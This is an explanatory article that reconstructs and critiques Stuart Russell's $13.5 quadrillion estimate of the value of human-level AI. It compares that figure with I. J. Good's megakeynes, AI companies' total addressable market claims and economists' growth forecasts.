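# Estimates of the total economic value of human-level AI

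## How did Stuart Russell arrive at $13.5 quadrillion?

The best-known estimate of the total value of human-level artificial intelligence is $13.5 quadrillion ($13,500 trillion). It comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell's book on how people could keep control of advanced AI. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote one of the field's main textbooks. His figure is the value today of all the extra goods and services the world would produce in future years if AI gave everyone on Earth a comfortable rich-country living standard. That is about $1.8 million for each of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2016. The figure measures the gain to humanity in general, not the earnings of AI companies.

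Human-level AI means AI that can do essentially all the work humans can do, including physical work, which robots would do under the AI's direction. The estimate would make little sense without robots, because houses, food and roads all take physical labour. Many writers call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Russell often writes "general-purpose AI", which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines as systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans, alone or in groups, perform well.

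### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. If a baker buys $1 of flour and sells the loaf for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. That $3 goes to people as wages and profits, so GDP can also be measured by adding up incomes, which is one of the three approaches in the IMF's *Measuring GDP*. Russell relies on this link between output and income to get from an income to a GDP.

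Russell's $13.5 quadrillion is a stock, which is an amount at one point in time, as the United Nations' *Flows, stocks and accounting rules* (2021) explains. An example is $200,000 in a savings account. World GDP ($76 trillion a year in 2016) is a different kind of quantity, a flow, which is an amount per period, such as a salary of $50,000 a year. The flow underlying Russell's figure is $674 trillion a year.

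Discounting converts a stream of future income into a single sum today, called its present value. Someone who can earn 5% on savings needs only $95.24 today to have $100 in a year, so $100 due in a year has a present value of $95.24. If it is due in ten years, its present value is $61.39. The yearly percentage is the discount rate, and the number that multiplies the future sum (0.9524 for one year at 5%) is the discount factor. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance British officials use to appraise public projects, gives three reasons for valuing later benefits less: people would rather have a benefit sooner, a catastrophe might happen first, and extra money matters less to people who have grown richer in the meantime.

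Net present value is the sum of all the discounted amounts. At a 5% discount rate, $100 received after one year and another $100 after two have a net present value of $95.24 plus $90.70, or $185.94.

A constant yearly income that never ends is called a perpetuity, and its present value is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. Ivo Welch's textbook chapter *Stock and Bond Valuation* gives the example of $2 a year for ever at 10%, which is worth $20. This is because $20 in an account that pays 10% yields $2 every year and never runs down. Distant payments add very little, and the first fifty in Welch's example account for $19.83 of the $20. Welch recommends the formula for quick estimates but warns against taking the results too seriously, since no firm lasts for ever and no discount rate stays constant.

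### From $10,133 to $100,000 a head

Russell estimates the value of a modest goal, which is to bring everyone, sustainably, to a standard of living that people in a developed country would call respectable. He sets aside indefinite life extension and faster-than-light travel as science fiction. His calculation has four steps, and the data are in an endnote.

1. "Respectable" means the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice Russell calls somewhat arbitrary. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2016 that was $100,000 a year.
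2. World GDP per head in the same year was $10,133, according to the United Nations. The target is 9.87 times as much.
3. World GDP therefore has to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and the extra income is $674 trillion a year.
4. Russell treats the extra income as a perpetuity and discounts it at 5%. Dividing $674 trillion by 0.05 gives $13,480 trillion, which he rounds to $13,500 trillion.

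The arithmetic is correct, but some of the inputs need a comment.

The $100,000 appears to be the income of an individual worker. Russell's endnote gives the percentile and the survey but not whether the figure is for individuals or households. *United States Income Brackets and Percentiles in 2017*, by the finance blogger PK (2020), breaks down a separate Census Bureau survey by percentile. It puts the 88th percentile for individuals in the workforce at $100,002 in 2016, almost exactly Russell's number, against a median of $37,610. But Russell's calculation assigns $100,000 to every person, including children and retirees, so a couple with two children would account for $400,000 of GDP a year, which is more than "respectable".

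Russell's starting figure of $76 trillion is a total at market exchange rates, so it understates how much the world's people actually consume. Prices are lower in poorer countries, where a haircut costs much less than in New York. The IMF notes that for most of these countries, the market rate differs from the rate that would equalise purchasing power by a factor of two to four.

Russell's estimate also leaves out the cost of developing the AI and building the robots. A business computing a net present value would subtract such costs, but Russell subtracts only the $76 trillion that the world produces anyway. GDP also makes no deduction for wear and tear on machinery, as the IMF points out, and an economy that ran on robots would have a lot of machinery to replace.

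The assumption that the income lasts forever matters less than the others. At a 5% discount rate, more than nine tenths of the $13,480 trillion comes from the first fifty years. The assumption that the full $674 trillion a year starts immediately matters much more.

### A slower start

In endnote 56 of the book, Russell says the value falls to $9,400 trillion if the growth phases in over ten years and to $6,800 trillion if it phases in over twenty. The same endnote mentions a far larger estimate by the mathematician I. J. Good. Russell does not give the formula for the phase-in, but the simple one reconstructed below reproduces both of his figures.

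Suppose world GDP grows by the same percentage every year until it reaches 9.87 times its starting level after T years, and then stays there. Suppose also that each year's income counts for 0.95 of the income of the year before. In trillions of dollars, the value is then

```
sum over t from 0 to T-1 of  0.95^t × 76 × (9.87^(t/T) − 1)
   +  0.95^T × 13,480
```

The first line adds up the extra income during the phase-in. GDP in year t is 76 × 9.87^(t/T). Subtracting the original 76 gives the gain, and multiplying by 0.95^t discounts it. The second line is the full perpetuity, which now begins T years later.

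| Trillions of dollars, except growth | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world GDP per year in the phase-in | 25.7% | 12.1% |
| Present value of the gains during the phase-in | 1,309 | 1,983 |
| Present value of the perpetuity that follows | 8,071 | 4,832 |
| Total | 9,380 | 6,815 |
| Russell's figure | 9,400 | 6,800 |

Both totals round to the printed figures, and the obvious alternatives do not. If GDP rose by an equal number of dollars each year, rather than an equal percentage, the totals would be about $10,300 trillion and $8,200 trillion. The difference is large because most of the gains from steady percentage growth come late. Halfway through, the world would have less than a quarter of the extra $674 trillion.

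Russell writes of a "discount factor of 5 percent", which taken literally would make a dollar next year worth five cents. He could mean a discount rate of 5%, with a factor of 1/1.05, or a loss of 5% a year, with a factor of 0.95. Both readings can give the same headline figure. A perpetuity is an infinite geometric series, and UBC Sauder (2020), in teaching notes on finance, writes its value as the payment divided by one minus the discount factor. That is 20 times the yearly income with a factor of 0.95 and the first payment today, or with a rate of 5% and the first payment in a year. The phase-in figures fit the factor of 0.95 better, since a 5% rate would give about 9,540 and 7,030. So Russell probably used 0.95, though other combinations of assumptions might come equally close.

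The estimate depends heavily on timing. The $13.5 quadrillion figure assumes that the world becomes ten times as rich overnight. If the same increase took twenty years, which would still require far faster growth than the world economy has ever had, the value would fall by half.

### How AI would produce the gain

The calculation so far doesn't depend on AI, since any cause that multiplied world output by ten would be worth the same amount. Russell himself calls such figures "made-up numbers" until someone can explain by what means AI would make people so much richer. His own answer starts from the fact that people cannot, on average, consume more than they produce, so AI can make everyone richer only by raising the output of goods and services per person.

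Russell's example is the self-driving taxi, which was still mostly a prospect in 2019. If ten people can manage a fleet of a thousand vehicles, each of them provides a hundred times as much transport as a driver with one car. Automation can also multiply output per worker in the factories that make the cars and the mines that supply the metal. Russell points to iron-ore mines in northern Australia, some of which already ran almost without people.

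But one industry cannot make the world ten times as rich, however productive it becomes. If taxis and other driving employed 5% of all workers, and automation freed nearly all of them for other jobs, the rest of the economy would have about 5% more labour and total output would rise by roughly 5%. A tenfold rise requires similar gains in nearly every industry. Special-purpose systems would achieve this slowly, because each needs its own expensive research, design and testing, so Russell's case depends on the AI being general.

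He explains the point with travel. In the seventeenth century, a return trip from Europe to Australia would have required years of planning and carried a high risk of death. Now it takes a few taps on a phone. In the slides of a later lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell gave rough estimates of a billion dollars and ten years for the trip in 1800, and a thousand dollars and one day in 2020. Transport has become a service that people can use without organising anything themselves, and he argues that general-purpose AI would turn everything else into a service too. Someone who wanted a bridge, a school or dinner for a hundred guests would no longer need layers of contractors and specialists, because the AI would already have all their knowledge and skills. Only the bodies would differ, with legged robots for construction or surgery, wheeled ones for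 freight and flying ones for inspections.

Russell points out that world GDP per head has already risen tenfold once, between 1820 and 2010. That rise averaged about 1.2% a year and depended on railways, electricity, cars, computers and many other inventions. He says a second tenfold rise would require no further technological revolution beyond AI itself, which would use what already exists "more effectively and at greater scale".

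This is the best part of the argument. Millions of Americans already earn $100,000 a year, so the target is well defined and known to be physically possible for some people without new inventions. The world lacks the labour and organisation to supply the same goods and services to 7.5 billion people, and AI that can do all human work would, by definition, supply both. The historical comparison is weaker because it shows that a tenfold rise can happen but provides little evidence about how quickly. The phase-in figures assume growth ten to twenty times as fast as the average for those 190 years.

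Production also requires land and raw materials. Russell concedes that these are finite, so population cannot grow without limit and not everyone can have "a mansion in a private park". AI cannot give everyone high status either, since only 1% of people can be in the top 1% of anything. In the 2022 essay, which repeats the figures unchanged, he expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive.

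The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the same $100,000, but world GDP could rise tenfold with most of the gain going to a few people. In the book, Russell sets "politics and economics aside" when he describes what everyone could have. The essay is more explicit that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard the technology and its benefits, and that economic incentives may sometimes slow its spread.

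Some omissions lower the estimate instead. Russell lists benefits beyond material living standards, including a personal tutor for every child, better treatments for disease, and expert legal and financial advice for people who could never afford it. GDP may capture little of this because it values goods and services largely at the price people pay, and Russell expects AI tutoring to cost next to nothing per child. If a family replaced an expensive tutor with a better, nearly free one, the family would be better off, but measured GDP could fall.

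## How much does the figure change when its assumptions change?

Russell's total could easily halve or double even if the AI's abilities stayed the same. The table below changes one input at a time, except in the last two rows, which change several at once. Russell published the first value and the one for a twenty-year phase-in. The others are new calculations using his method, rounded to the nearest hundred.

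| Assumption | Present value, trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Russell's inputs (5% discount rate, immediate jump) | 13,500 |
| Discount rate of 3% | 22,500 |
| Discount rate of 7% | 9,600 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 6,700 |
| Gain keeps growing by 2% a year after the jump | 22,500 |
| Gain keeps growing by 4% a year | 67,400 |
| Gain keeps growing by 5% a year or more | no finite value |
| World without AI grows by 2% a year until it reaches $750 trillion | 12,500 |
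| World without AI grows by 3% a year until it reaches $750 trillion | 11,700 |
| Target equal to US GDP per head in 2016 ($58,000) | 7,200 |
| World GDP and population of 2025, target still $100,000 | 14,100 |
| The same, with the target raised to $133,000 for inflation | 19,500 |
| Twenty-year phase-in | 6,800 |
| Twenty-year phase-in, and 3% growth without AI | 5,200 |
| Twenty-year phase-in, 3% growth without AI, and the $58,000 target | 2,300 |

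### The discount rate and later growth

The formula divides the yearly gain by the discount rate, so halving the rate doubles the result. Russell gives no reason for choosing 5%. Governments often use about 3% for public projects, and investors in risky businesses commonly want 10% or more, so the range in the table is not extreme. A lower rate also gives more weight to the distant future. The first fifty years account for 99% of the value at a 10% rate, but 77% at 3%.

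Growth after the jump has the same effect as a lower discount rate. Russell's calculation assumes that the world becomes ten times as rich and then stops growing, which is odd if machines can do research. If the extra income kept growing at a rate g, its value would be 674/(r − g), where r is the discount rate, so 2% growth discounted at 5% gives the same answer as no growth discounted at 3%.

When g equals r, each year's gain is worth as much today as the previous year's, so the sum grows without limit. Every further century would add about $64,000 trillion. An infinite answer mainly means that the formula no longer applies, since no economy can grow by 5% a year forever. The finite answers also call for caution, because even with growth of 4%, most of the $67,400 trillion comes from income more than fifty years away, which nobody can forecast.

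### The world without AI

Russell subtracts a flat $76 trillion a year, as if the world economy would stop growing without AI. It grew by 2.9% in 2025, according to the World Bank, and the IMF forecasts 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Population growth accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of the 2025 growth. Because more people would also raise the cost of giving everyone $100,000, the per-person rate of 2% is probably the better one to use here.

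If the world economy grew 3% a year without AI, its output would reach $750 trillion a year in about 77 years, and AI would add nothing after that. This lowers the total by only 13%, because most of the catching up happens in later decades, which are heavily discounted. At a 5% discount rate, half the value of a perpetuity comes from its first 14 years, and after 14 years of 3% growth, the world without AI would still be producing only about $115 trillion a year.

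Growth without AI matters more if the gains from AI arrive slowly, because the early years then contribute much less. If the gains take twenty years to phase in, assuming 3% growth without AI lowers the value by about a quarter, from $6,800 trillion to $5,200 trillion.

### The income target

US GDP per head was about $58,000 in 2016. At Russell's target of $100,000, the average person on Earth would be about 70% richer than the average American was that year. GDP per head is not directly comparable with a worker's pay, partly because it includes income that no person receives directly, such as the profits that companies retain.

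Russell's estimate assumes everyone receives the same amount, so either people who already receive more than $100,000 would have to receive less or the total would have to be larger.

Raising everyone to the US average instead would require a world GDP of $435 trillion, a gain of $359 trillion a year. At a 5% discount rate, that gain is worth about $7,200 trillion, roughly half of Russell's figure. This is probably the most important correction, because the average American already has what most people would call a respectable living standard.

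Using more recent data changes the figure less. The World Bank puts world GDP in 2025 at $118.35 trillion and the population at 8.22 billion, or $14,406 per head. Bringing everyone to $100,000 would then add $704 trillion a year, worth $14,100 trillion. But US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so a target with the same buying power would be about $133,000, which raises the value to $19,500 trillion. The adjusted target is 9.2 times world GDP per head, compared with 9.9 times in Russell's original, so the gap he described has barely narrowed.

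### Why 5% is hard to combine with very fast growth

Russell keeps the discount rate at 5% while world income rises tenfold. Standard economic theory implies that growth this fast would push interest rates up. The usual formula is the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

```
r = rho + theta × g
```

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Rho is the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later or may never come. Theta measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. Someone with twice the income gets half as much benefit from another dollar if theta is 1, and a quarter as much if theta is 2.

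The rule follows from how people save and borrow. Those who expect to be far richer in ten years want to spend some of that money now, so they save less or try to borrow. Interest rates then rise until enough people are willing to lend.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the rule to AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. It sets rho at 1% and theta at 1. Ordinary growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. Russell's ten-year phase-in requires growth of nearly 26% a year, so the same settings imply a rate of about 27%. A twenty-year phase-in implies about 13%.

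A fixed 5% is therefore too low while the world is getting richer. It may also be too high afterwards, because world output in Russell's scenario stops growing at $750 trillion, and without growth the Ramsey rule sets the discount rate equal to rho. With rho at 1%, the perpetuity is worth $67,400 trillion on the day it starts. Discounting that over ten years at about 27% gives $6,200 trillion, and the gains during the phase-in add $400 trillion. The total is $6,600 trillion, compared with Russell's $9,400 trillion for the same ten-year phase-in. The Ramsey rule removes the inconsistency of using a fixed rate, but its result still depends on rho, which economists dispute. Raising rho from 1% to 2% reduces the total to $3,200 trillion.

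### Evidence from interest rates

Chow and colleagues also tested whether interest rates rise with expected growth by comparing professional forecasters' ten-year growth expectations with real interest rates in up to 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher rates, and their estimates of theta from changes over time ranged from 0.2 to 1, averaging 0.53. At 0.53, a ten-year phase-in would imply a rate of nearly 15%, still three times Russell's. However, expected growth explained between 1% and 27% of the variation in interest rates, depending on the comparison. The evidence also comes from economies where forecasters expected ordinary growth, so it is very uncertain whether it applies to a tenfold rise.

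If investors expected such a rise soon, long-term interest rates should already be high. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In their 2023 paper, they note that the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of only 2.6% a year over the following decade, but warn against taking that calculation seriously.

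Later evidence is harder to interpret. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at US government bonds around the dates when five AI companies released major models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. For randomly drawn dates, average changes this large occurred only about 2% to 3% of the time for bonds of ten years or more. With a window of five days on either side, the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

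Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields suggest that the releases made investors less optimistic about growth. They could also mean that investors saw a lower chance of human extinction, or of such abundance that owning assets would no longer matter. Andrews and Farboodi show that bond prices cannot distinguish between the two outcomes, because savings would be useless in both.

PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its explanation is plausible. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may want more safe assets and accept a lower return on them.

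Economic theory no longer gives a clear direction for interest rates either. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where the richest households will control the most AI labour, and finds that competition for wealth raises interest rates before the AI arrives. But in a newer model by the same economist, the return on safe assets falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. These figures come from the model's abstract, reprinted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

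This last result would make it unclear which discount rate to use in Russell's calculation. If the gains from AI were as safe as government bonds, the rate would be near zero and their present value would be almost infinite. If they were as risky as shares, the rate would be 20%, and $674 trillion a year would have a present value of about $3,400 trillion. The gains seem closer to shares in risk, since nobody can guarantee a tenfold rise in income.

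### What a tenfold rise is worth to people

Russell adds up dollars, but an extra $1,000 matters far more to someone with $2,000 a year than to someone with $90,000. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, the case where theta is 1. Every doubling of income then adds the same welfare, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 counts as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, which takes five times as much money.

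Someone who goes from the world average of $10,133 a year to $100,000 gains $89,867 a year. On the logarithmic scale, the gain in welfare is ln(9.87) × $10,133, or about $23,200, measured at the value a dollar has to that person today. For the whole world, the gain is ln(9.87) × $76 trillion, or $174 trillion a year rather than $674 trillion.

The answer depends heavily on theta, which Chow and colleagues say economists usually set somewhere between 0.5 and 5.

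| Theta | Welfare gain, trillions of today's dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally, as in Russell's sum) | 674 |
| 0.5 | 325 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 174 |
| 2 | 68 |

With theta at 2, no rise in income could ever be worth more than $76 trillion a year, however large it was.

Dividing $174 trillion by 5% gives a present value of about $3,500 trillion, a quarter of Russell's figure. But this may count the same effect twice, because part of a 5% discount rate normally reflects people being richer later, and using the logarithm already accounts for that. If the rate includes only rho, at 1%, the value is $17,400 trillion, which is more than Russell's figure. So diminishing returns do not by themselves prove that his total is too high.

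The $174 trillion figure is also calculated as if everyone had the average income. If half the world instead had $2,000 a year and the other half about $18,300, the average would be the same, but raising everyone to $100,000 would be worth $213 trillion a year, because the poorer half's income would rise fiftyfold. If the richer half received the whole gain, world GDP would be just as high, but the welfare gain would be only $91 trillion. The figure therefore depends more on who gets the money than on most of the assumptions in the first table.

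### What GDP misses and what money cannot buy

All these figures rely on GDP as a measure of what people consume, and GDP accounts poorly for new products. On a podcast by the research institute Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gives the example of an economy whose only product is horses. Its people can ride them, drink their milk and use their skins. Doubling the number of horses doubles GDP, so GDP can rise without limit, but no number of horses would give anyone the living standard of a middle-class American.

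Russell's gain is partly of this kind, since he expects AI to supply more of what already exists. Extra copies of familiar goods should lose their value quickly, as the logarithm implies. But most people do not yet have what $100,000 buys, so much of the gain would be new to them. If AI also led to inventions that people want very badly, such as the immortality pills Trammell mentions, an extra dollar could stay valuable even in a rich world. In that case $174 trillion would be too low, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that interest rates would not have to rise with growth.

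Health is probably the largest omission. Besides better treatments for disease, Russell expects broad improvements in mental health. GDP includes what people spend on treatment but not the value of being well. Trammell notes that as countries get richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on medicine. If that pattern holds, good health would be worth more to people in Russell's richer world than it is now.

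GDP has a similar problem with free services. A free search engine counts toward GDP mainly through the advertising it sells. Economists can estimate its value to users by asking people how much money they would want to give it up, and Russell's notes cite one such experiment. He expects much of what AI provides to be cheap to copy, and compares fighting over it to fighting over digital copies of a newspaper.

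Land is different because AI cannot make more of it. Chow and colleagues think the price of land and raw materials could soar if AI can replace labour but not them, but they stress that this is uncertain. Suppose people spend a fifth of their income on things in fixed supply, such as housing in good locations. A tenfold rise in everything else would then be worth about $139 trillion a year on the logarithmic scale instead of $174 trillion, since everyone would have more money to bid for the same places. Russell proposes easing the shortage by mining elsewhere in the solar system and building habitats in space, which he admits is science fiction.

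Concern for status is the hardest limit on the value of Russell's gain. If people cared only about having more than their neighbours, raising everyone's income by the same proportion would be worth nothing, however much GDP rose. Few people are like that all the time, but the more they are, the less the gain is worth. Russell hopes that cultures will gradually give less weight to pride and envy.

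## What do other estimates say?

Other estimates of the value of AI run from a few hundred billion dollars a year to more than two million trillion dollars in total. They differ so much mainly because they count different things. I. J. Good counted the survival of humanity. AI companies count the wages their products might replace. Economists count extra output, as Russell did, but often for AI well below human level.

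### Survival

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which would make it far more capable than human-level AI. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

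Good estimated the value of such a machine before considering how to build one economically. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He argued that the machine would be worth far more, and that since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, "it might not be extravagant to put the value at a megakeynes". A megakeynes is a million times the value of Keynes, or £100,000 trillion.

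Russell converts Good's estimate to about $2.2 million trillion in 2016 dollars, 163 times Russell's own figure. The conversion is easy to reproduce. A pound bought $2.80 when Good was writing, so his estimate was worth $280,000 trillion then, and US consumer prices rose almost eightfold between the early 1960s and 2016.

Like Russell's figure, the megakeynes is a stock and counts a gain to humanity in general, but Good did not calculate it from income. It comes to about $290 million for each person alive in 2016. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so saving everyone would be worth $75,000 trillion, about a thirtieth of a megakeynes. The figure makes sense only if it includes a great many future generations, and Good may have chosen it simply because he liked the prefix "mega".

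The value of an ultra-intelligent machine depends partly on what would happen without it. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," which I. J. Good wrote during the Cold War, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." If humanity would probably survive anyway, only the increase in its chance of survival should count toward the machine's value.

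Good was unsure whether the value was positive. In the passage on the megakeynes, he wrote that "the sign is uncertain" and mentioned that people might become redundant. He later grew more pessimistic. In autobiographical notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

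This doubt matters more than the size of the number. If the machine would gain humanity one megakeynes with probability p and otherwise lose it the same amount, its expected value is 2p − 1 megakeynes. That is 0.2 megakeynes if p is 60%, and −0.2 if p is 40%.

### Wages that AI might replace

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion in its 2026 prospectus. Companies often give investors this figure when they first sell shares to the public. It is the yearly revenue they would have if they won every possible customer. SpaceX's figure leaves out China and Russia but is still only slightly less than US GDP, as Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) points out.

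AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of this market, and space, Starlink internet and mobile service account for close to $2 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). AI for businesses makes up $22.7 trillion of the AI portion, according to the Oman Observer's *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly has an even larger figure. According to Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, the Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market was worth over $30 trillion. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The $30 trillion figure is therefore a newspaper's earlier account of what the company planned to say, and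 it has no published method.

Wages could account for numbers this large, but existing software budgets could not. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes an analyst as saying that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. The venture investor Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that if Claude does a job from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". The world's workers earn roughly half of world GDP, or about $60 trillion a year, so $30 trillion would be about half of all pay.

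When AI replaces a worker, the AI company does not earn that worker's wage. If a firm replaces a bookkeeper paid $80,000 a year with an AI service that costs $10,000, the AI company receives only the $10,000.

- The payroll replaced is $80,000.
- The AI company's revenue is $10,000.
- If computing and staff cost the AI company $7,000, its profit is $3,000.
- The world's output has not yet risen at all, because the firm still has one set of books.

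The firm keeps the other $70,000 or passes it on to its customers. Output rises only when the bookkeeper, or the computing power, produces something extra. If the bookkeeper finds other work worth $50,000 a year, the gain is $50,000 minus the value of what the AI's resources could otherwise have produced.

Using the full wage probably overstates revenue from existing work, because a firm would have little reason to replace a bookkeeper with an AI that cost as much. But it can also understate total revenue if lower prices increase demand. If bookkeeping became 90% cheaper and people bought twenty times as much of it, revenue would be double the old payroll.

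Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter despite revenue of $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that pace, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and $30 trillion is about 440 times that. The ratio is even higher for SpaceX, whose claimed market is about 1,500 times its annual revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*.

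Companies use these figures to help sell shares. A total addressable market has no date or probability attached, so a company can fall far short of it without having made a wrong forecast. In 2019, Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by valuing every mile people travel in private cars and on public transport. Its 2024 revenue was $44 billion, less than 1% of that.

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who specialises in valuing companies, calls market size a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and describes a $22 trillion estimate for xAI as "more hallucination than estimate". He still thinks any analysis of AI as a business has to start with the size of the market. There is evidence that the market has room to grow. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at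 least $100,000 a year, and that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter.

Investors need far less than $30 trillion in revenue to justify the share price. Damodaran calculates that a $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic would require close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years. That is 4% of the reported market. He assumes that 30% of revenue becomes profit after tax and that investors require a 10% return. At that return, the valuation has to grow to $5.2 trillion in ten years. Revenue of $1.2 trillion would yield $360 billion of profit a year, which would support that valuation if profits then kept growing by about 3% a year.

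The reported market is easier to compare with Russell's estimate when converted from an annual flow to a stock. At a 5% discount rate, $30 trillion a year forever has a present value of $600 trillion, a little over 4% of his $13,500 trillion. But the $600 trillion is the value of payments for work, most of which people already do, while Russell's figure is the value of goods and services that nobody produces now. If AI did ten times as much work at a tenth of the price, sellers' revenue would stay the same. Russell's estimate would include the extra work, but a total addressable market would not.

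### Extra output

Economists' forecasts are more like Russell's calculation because they concern GDP. They range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Over ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make an economy 1% larger than it would otherwise be, while growth of 30% a year would make it almost 14 times its starting size.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. He estimated that AI could in principle affect about a fifth of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by 0.66% over the decade. Extra investment brings the rise in GDP to about 1%, or 0.1 percentage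 points a year.

Acemoglu's result concerns the AI of 2023, though people sometimes cite it against predictions like Russell's. He took the savings from experiments with that generation of tools, which helped people write or answer customers faster. His formula would give a small estimate even for AI that could help with every task, since a 14% saving on all tasks raises productivity by only 14%. The formula leaves out the main effect of human-level AI, which is that the supply of workers could grow as fast as people can build computers and robots.

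Other forecasts for AI short of human level are higher, though still far below Russell's tenfold rise. Cunningham's (2025) survey of published forecasts includes one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model of 0.15 points a year and one from the bank Goldman Sachs of just under 1.5 points a year for ten years. Goldman Sachs also estimated in 2023 that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could eventually raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. Received every year forever and discounted at 5%, that gain would be worth about $140 trillion, roughly a hundredth of Russell's figure.

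The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in the G7 economies if businesses adopt it slowly, and up to 1.3 points if they adopt it quickly and its abilities expand. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) calculates that an extra 1.3 points would add $416 billion to US GDP in the first year. After ten years of this extra growth on top of ordinary growth of 2%, the US would produce about $5 trillion a year more than without it.

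How much AI could raise output depends heavily on whether it can do nearly all tasks or only half of them. Suppose an economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and machines do some of them at no cost. All the workers can then move to the tasks that remain. If machines do half the tasks, output can double. If they do 90%, it can rise tenfold, and if they do 99%, a hundredfold. So Russell's tenfold rise would require machines to do about 90% of tasks, even if every displaced worker could switch to the remaining 10%, which many could not do in practice.

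*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, models two extreme scenarios. In the "Tool World", AI consists of specialised systems that help people work but never act independently. In the "Agent World", AI performs tasks on its own at least as well as people and can copy itself. Sytsma ran a growth model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Yearly GDP growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World than in the Tool World, with a median difference of 2.6 points. The average exceeds the median because some runs produced very large differences.

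This gives a rough idea of what a country would give up by keeping AI purely assistive. Suppose a $32 trillion economy, about the size of the US, grows by 2% a year in the Tool World. After twenty years it would produce $48 trillion a year. If growth were higher by the median difference, it would produce $79 trillion, and if it were higher by the average difference, $99 trillion. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of the output lost over the twenty years would be about $136 trillion in the median case and $215 trillion in the average case.

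These amounts are only part of the full value of AI, since the Tool World also benefits from AI. They also depend on the assumption that autonomous AI works safely, so RAND calls its results an upper bound. It describes the safe and aligned systems of the Agent World as "unproven". If autonomous AI might cause serious harm, forgoing it would cost less than these amounts.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what happens in the long run once computers can do all economically valuable work. His *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy must have more of in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can do without. As long as some bottleneck work still needs people, extra computing power runs into a shortage of workers. As computing power grows, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, although people may keep some of the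 supplementary work. In simplified form, output is then

```
output = A × (C + h × L)
```

Here C is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, h is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. The equation is linear, so each additional computer adds as much output as the one before, and growth no longer depends on the number of people.

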